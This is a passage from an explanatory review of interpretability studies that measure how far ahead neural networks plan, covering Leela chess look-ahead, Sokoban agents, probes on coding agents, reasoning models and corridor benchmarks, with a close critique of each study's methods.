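An agent that compares futures should also respond to changes in the line it doesn't choose. Cruz's 609 two-branch puzzles test this. In each puzzle, Leela had to split its probability between two first moves and give at least 70% to one reply and one follow-up in each line. The player's moves in the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the best line could not end in checkmate.

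In the set labelled 123425, the main line lands on squares 1, 2 and 3 and the alternative on squares 4, 2 and 5, so the opponent's reply lands on square 2 in both. Patching square 4, where the alternative's first ply lands, consistently made Leela more likely to choose the main line. Patching square 5, where its third ply lands, often did so too, and the same held with the lines reversed.

The direction of this effect has a simpler explanation than the network weighing one line against another. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so when Leela splits most of its probability between two moves, anything that weakens one of them strengthens the other. The result therefore shows that each first move is supported by its own follow-up, in the same position and at the same time, but not that the network compares the lines before the output stage turns scores into probabilities.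 L12H12 fits this reading, because it links the third ply to the first within each line and makes no links between the lines.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

The chess results so far come from positions where Leela gives the winning move a substantial probability. Sandmann and colleagues studied the 8,648 puzzles mentioned earlier in which a middle layer favours the winning move but the final output does not. They call these forgotten puzzles and found them with the logit lens, which passes a middle layer's activations to the output stage as if the later layers had added nothing. This shows which move the network would play if it stopped at that layer.

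Leela's look-ahead seems to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Probes can decode the third ply, and patching its landing square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, as in solved puzzles, though the effect was somewhat smaller. Removing the single L12H12 attention weight from the third ply's landing square to the first's lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In one mate in two, it cut that move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network therefore encodes the winning follow-up and uses it to make the right first move more likely, but still plays a different move.

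Sandmann and colleagues attribute this forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. In 63.4% of the puzzles, Leela still has the solution after the last attention stage and loses it only in the final feed-forward stage.

To test the explanation, they steered Leela away from safe play. They used positions from ordinary games to find the change in activations that makes Leela give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the layer 13 activations in the opposite direction. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the same steering solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before.

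Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general collection that no layer had solved, so it does more than recover moves that the network had already found. Puzzles tend to reward sacrifices, so a push towards riskier moves would help with or without look-ahead. Steering solved a higher share of the forgotten puzzles in the same collection, 62.4%, which suggests that it both recovers moves already found and favours riskier ones.

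Leela's policy network learns to match how often a tree search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1% of the visits went to the winning move on average, so the training doesn't reward safe play in these positions. They think the network learned a preference for safe play that works in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it fails.

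Forgotten puzzles show why it is risky to treat a decodable horizon as a description of behaviour. Nearly a quarter of them are mates in two, where looking two plies past the first move is enough to find the win. A probe would correctly show that Leela's network computes that far ahead, but Leela's moves don't reflect it, so someone who saw only the moves would conclude that it doesn't look that far.

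The causal horizon can depend on what counts as an effect. In many forgotten puzzles, the third ply affects the probability of a move, but it usually doesn't change the chosen move because Leela wasn't going to play the winning move anyway. The definition of E(k) above counts only changes in the chosen move, so it would miss look-ahead that could affect that move after a small change to the network, such as steering.

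### Learned patterns or look-ahead

Even a clear causal effect does not show why the present move depends on a distant one. Leela learned by imitating the results of tree searches in many positions, so it could have learned that a certain arrangement of knight, rook and exposed king goes with a knight move to g6 and a rook move to h4. The arrangement would then activate both squares at once. A probe would decode the rook move, and patching h4 would weaken the knight move by disrupting the pattern, even though the network had never worked out what follows from the knight move. In that case, the decodable horizon would measure the length of the lines in the training data that the network has learned to recognise.

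Jenner and colleagues have the most direct evidence for chess. Leela has attention heads whose weights follow the legal moves of one type of piece, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network computes what the third ply would achieve, it might use these heads to find which squares the piece could reach from its new position. The researchers therefore blocked heads of the matching type from passing on information from the third ply's landing square, except to the square the piece came from. In the example, this keeps the network from using the rook heads to find what a rook on h4 would attack. The intervention lowered the log odds of the top move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

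This is hard to explain if the network has only memorized that two moves go together. But a more elaborate pattern, such as "a rook can reach a square from which it attacks the king", would also rely on the rook heads. Such a pattern includes the consequences of a move, so it differs little from a short look-ahead.

A second reply is that Cruz found L12H12 responds to the same sacrifice pattern at several distances. Cruz counts this as evidence of a general mechanism, but describes the mechanism as pattern-matching, which is consistent with both readings.

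The case against mere pattern matching is stronger in Sokoban, because researchers have found the steps between the present board and the distant push. The plan-extension kernels encode how each move changes a box's position, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes them as part of a learned transition model, a model of what each action does. A network that only matched remembered board patterns would not need these kernels, and would be unlikely to complete the longer routes that this network completed on enlarged boards after researchers strengthened its weights. Bush and colleagues also show levels in which the agent's decoded plan adapts when walls appear or disappear during play, though these are selected examples.

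Even so, a rule that extends routes until they meet a wall is only part of planning as Bush and colleagues define it. They require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. The interventions are good evidence that plans influence the agent's actions. The evidence that it evaluates them is mostly examples of the agent dropping a blocked or needlessly long route, and Taufeeque and colleagues found no stored value for competing plans.

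Cruz concludes that his methods cannot settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns. He suggests testing the network on versions of chess with slightly different rules. If a rule change made the usual follow-up to a move impossible, a network that works out consequences should stop preferring that move, while one that recalls familiar lines would keep playing it. The test would need a rule change that Leela can detect from its input, because it has no other way to learn about it.

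## The same measure in language models and coding agents

On a board, a probe has something definite to predict, such as the direction in which a box will leave a square. Text has no equally obvious target, and a language model's steps can be single tokens or long rounds of work. To measure a horizon for a language model, researchers have to choose what counts as a step and which part of the future to predict. Four recent studies made different choices and report distances ranging from two tokens to 25 rounds of programming work.

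### What coding agents encode about later versions of a program

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs tests in a loop. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) probed two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as the models worked on tasks from SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. They collected 22,714 runs, up to ten per task. In each step, the model writes reasoning and uses a tool. The median run has 52 steps but only two edits to the code.

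After every edit, the researchers saved the program and checked four things:

- whether the code parses or compiles
- whether it passes the benchmark's tests
- whether fewer tests fail than at the start
- whether a test that used to pass now fails (a regression)

Each answer remains the label until the next edit. The probe is a logistic regression on the 2,048 activations of one layer. Its score is the AUC, the measure used earlier for the Sokoban network's channels. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

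The best probes score 0.83 at predicting whether the current program passes the tests, 0.84 for whether it reduces failures and 0.79 for whether it causes regressions. For whether it parses, the best score is 0.78 on SWE-Bench Pro but below 0.60 on SWE-Bench Verified, where more than 92% of versions parse.

Silva and colleagues then trained a new probe for each distance k, up to 50 steps, to predict the label that will hold k steps later. They used only steps with at least 50 more to come, so every distance has the same sample. These are the approximate scores for Laguna-XS.2 on passing the tests:

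| Benchmark | Current program | 25 steps later | 50 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

They summarise this as above-chance prediction up to roughly 25 steps ahead, but the curves flatten at about 25 steps without falling to chance (0.5). On SWE-Bench Pro the score is still 0.60 at the last distance measured, so "above chance", taken literally, gives a horizon of at least 50 steps. The score of 0.52 on SWE-Bench Verified may be within sampling error of chance.

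At two edits per 52 steps, 25 steps cover only about one edit. The label also describes only how the program will do on its tests, not which file the agent will change or how. A probe could predict that label well without decoding anything like the planned pushes in Sokoban.

### Task difficulty and labels that rarely change

A probe that can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones will predict success better than chance at any distance. In an invented example, agents have a passing program at any given step in 50% of runs on the easier half of the tasks and in 30% on the harder half. A probe that decodes only which half a task belongs to has an AUC of 0.60, whether it predicts one step ahead or fifty. The score on SWE-Bench Pro at 50 steps is also 0.60, so a modest difference in difficulty could explain the whole flat part of the curve.

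The falling part has a simple possible explanation too. If two edits fall at random places in a 52-step run, the chance that neither falls within the next k steps is

(1 − k/52)²

which is 65% for ten steps and 27% for 25. In those cases the future label is the current label, and a probe that reads only the current program gets the same score as one that looks ahead. As k grows, the current program says less about the future one, and only the difficulty of the task is left. Together the two effects would produce a steep drop followed by a plateau, which is the shape that Silva and colleagues found.

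Silva and colleagues ran two controls, but neither rules out that the probes detect how hard a task is. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, but shuffling also destroys any link between labels and difficulty. Testing on unseen tasks keeps a probe from relying on memorised tasks, but it could still use general signs that a task is hard. Such signs would also help a probe transfer between the two benchmarks, as the probes for the current program did with a modest loss. Silva and colleagues also cite work in which a probe on the question alone predicts whether a language model will answer correctly.

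They have several runs of most tasks, so a better test would be whether the probe ranks runs that later pass above runs of the same task that later fail. This would hold difficulty constant. Further restricting the test to cases where the label changes between the current step and k steps later would remove the other effect. They report neither analysis.

A third missing comparison is an observation baseline, a classifier trained on the transcript alone, which would show how much the hidden states add. The agent's input contains everything it has written and every test result it has seen, so a hidden state may encode that the tests will fail because the agent has just read that they did. If the agent wrote "next I will rewrite the parser" five steps ago, its plan is already in the input. Silva and colleagues also didn't edit any activations, so their results don't show whether the agent uses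 what the probes decode.

### Local steps in written reasoning

The opposite conclusion comes from a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, built a probe called Tele-Lens that reads the hidden state at one token of the reasoning and predicts three things: each of the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer. For tokens, the probe computes

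h̃ = GELU((h + e_δ)A)B

probabilities = softmax(h̃L)

Here h is the hidden state, and e_δ is a learned list of numbers that tells the probe how many tokens ahead to predict. The matrix A reduces the result to 256 numbers, the GELU function makes the probe non-linear, and B expands the numbers back to their original size. L is the model's own output layer, which stays fixed during training. For the larger model, A and B together have 2.6 million weights, about 16,000 times as many as the smallest Sokoban probe. If this probe finds no plan, it is probably not because the probe is too simple.

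Xu and colleagues applied the measure to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained with reinforcement learning on the study's twelve tasks. They expected the second model to plan further ahead because its reasoning on these tasks is short and regular.

In one task, Parity, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models solve it by counting through the sequence in writing. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe for the final answer scored 0.51 just before the model counted the last digit and 0.97 just after, where guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen3-32B, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.94. Both models had the whole sequence in their input and could have worked out the answer one digit early, but the probe results show no sign that they did.

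However, parity is a harsh test because it gives no credit for partial progress. In the two problems that Xu and colleagues print, the target digit makes up 18 of 41 digits and 9 of 14. Each remaining digit therefore has a roughly even chance of changing the answer, so a model that had correctly worked ahead through all but one would still score about 50%. A Sokoban probe, by contrast, can detect a distant push even when the network has most of the other pushes wrong.

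The other two signals also point to local steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the right token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell for later tokens, up to the eighth. Accuracy stayed higher on tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. For Qwen3-32B, it was much lower on all tasks.

The probe predicted the length of the reasoning poorly on most tasks but well on Parity and on a task about sums. Xu and colleagues looked for a shortcut in these two tasks, of the kind that could affect the coding result. On both, the reasoning grows with the length of the input, which the model can see at the start. The probe did poorly on a third task, Cycle, where the model follows links through a network and the length of the reasoning depends on the route between two points.

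On questions about common sense or general knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens. This early prediction was less accurate than the answer the model gave when it had to reply without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret it as a rough impression of the answer. When the probe was very confident at the start, they skipped the reasoning and had Qwen3-32B answer at once. This happened on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and never on Parity, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. An early hidden state therefore carries information about how easy a question is, which makes the lack of a difficulty baseline for coding agents more of a concern.

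Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have no precise global plan. But a model that reasons in writing can keep its plan in the text and read it back later, so a short horizon in its hidden states doesn't rule out a long written plan. Similarly, a Sokoban agent with a short planning horizon can plan further ahead when given more thinking steps.

### A horizon that changes with the task

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found both patterns in the same kind of network, small transformers trained on an artificial grammar and on a path-finding task. Instead of training a probe, they compared compressed codes of hidden states to measure how much information the computation on the prompt shares with the model's state at each token it later writes.

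In the grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token. In path-finding, the prompt lists the links of a network in random order and the model has to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On routes with two intermediate points, the model's computation on the prompt shared more information with the second point than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as the Sokoban agents partly do. They also note that the links leave less uncertainty about the last point.

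The routes have at most four intermediate points, so these results can't show a long horizon in tokens. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) suggests that small transformers may only be able to plan a few steps ahead. Those trained from scratch for the paper mostly solved planning problems of depth three, but their skill dropped quickly towards zero at greater depths, and making the networks larger didn't help.

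Each path-finding problem also has two correct routes and a decoy that shares no intermediate points with them. Looking only at problems the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared the information that the prompt computation holds about the correct route it didn't take with the information about the decoy:

| Training method | Ratio, short routes | Ratio, long routes | Long routes solved |
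|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens at once | 6.29 | 1.82 | 85% |

A ratio above 1 means the model holds more information about the unused correct route. Both models have ratios above 1, but much less clearly on long routes. The two training methods did not differ consistently in horizon or ratio.

### A horizon from behaviour alone

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tested planning using only the models' outputs. They reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide and 5 to 100 squares long, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, and asked reasoning models to write out the whole solution. Each model attempted each length 32 times, in four orientations, and had to give exactly the right sequence of moves. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, all released in 2025, got steadily worse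 once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and they failed almost completely on the longest corridors.

The solution is the same move repeated, so this test contains no choices to plan. Monti and colleagues think that the models mostly lose count. If a model makes a counting error with probability p at each square, it solves a corridor of length ℓ with probability of about

(1 − p)^ℓ

A second experiment supports this. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in a formal language, and a standard planning program then found the moves. Accuracy improved modestly. Only seven of the 320 runs had syntax errors, and most of the other failures were valid descriptions of a corridor of the wrong length, which the planner couldn't correct.

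The preprint interpreted the decline as a basic limit on planning ahead. The published version by Monti and colleagues instead attributes it to errors that the model can't undo and that build up as it writes. The second explanation fits the evidence better, and it implies that the 25 moves measure reliability more than foresight.

### Comparing the marks

Several of these distances look similar, but each depends on a different unit and a different mark:

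| Source | One step | What the score requires | Mark | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taufeeque and colleagues | A Sokoban move | Direction of a box push | At least 90% of pushes | 50 moves |
| Silva and colleagues | A round of reasoning and tool use | Whether the program passes its tests | Above chance | About 25 steps as reported, at least 50 on one benchmark |
| Xu and colleagues | A token | The exact token, in five guesses | More than 50% | 2 tokens |
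| Monti and colleagues | A Sokoban move | The complete solution | Start of the steady decline | About 25 moves |

Much of the contrast between the coding agents' 25 steps and the two tokens in the third row comes from the units. A median coding run contains about 36,000 tokens, so 25 steps cover roughly 17,000 tokens, while the probe for the next tokens predicted at most eight tokens ahead. The probes that Xu and colleagues trained on the final answer and the length of the reasoning predicted much further ahead, from the first tokens of the reasoning to its end. The labels also differ, since whether the tests will pass is a coarse fact that can hold for thousands of tokens, while the exact next words can change with every choice the model makes.

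The measured horizon depends just as much on the threshold a probe must reach. If the coding probes had to reach an AUC of 0.9, the agents would have no horizon, since even the probes for the current program reach only 0.84. An AUC of 0.9 isn't the same as 90% accuracy, but the Sokoban result clearly meets a much higher standard than the coding result.

The corridor formula shows how much the horizon depends on the mark. A model that makes an error at 2.7% of squares solves half of the corridors of length 25. Its horizon is 25 squares if the mark is 50%, but only 3 if the mark is 90%, and more than 80 if the mark is 10%. The 25 steps reported for coding agents would also shrink if the mark were high enough for the probe to be useful. An AUC of 0.65 means that the probe ranks a passing program above a failing one in about two pairs out of three, which is a weak basis for stopping an agent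 25 steps before its work fails.
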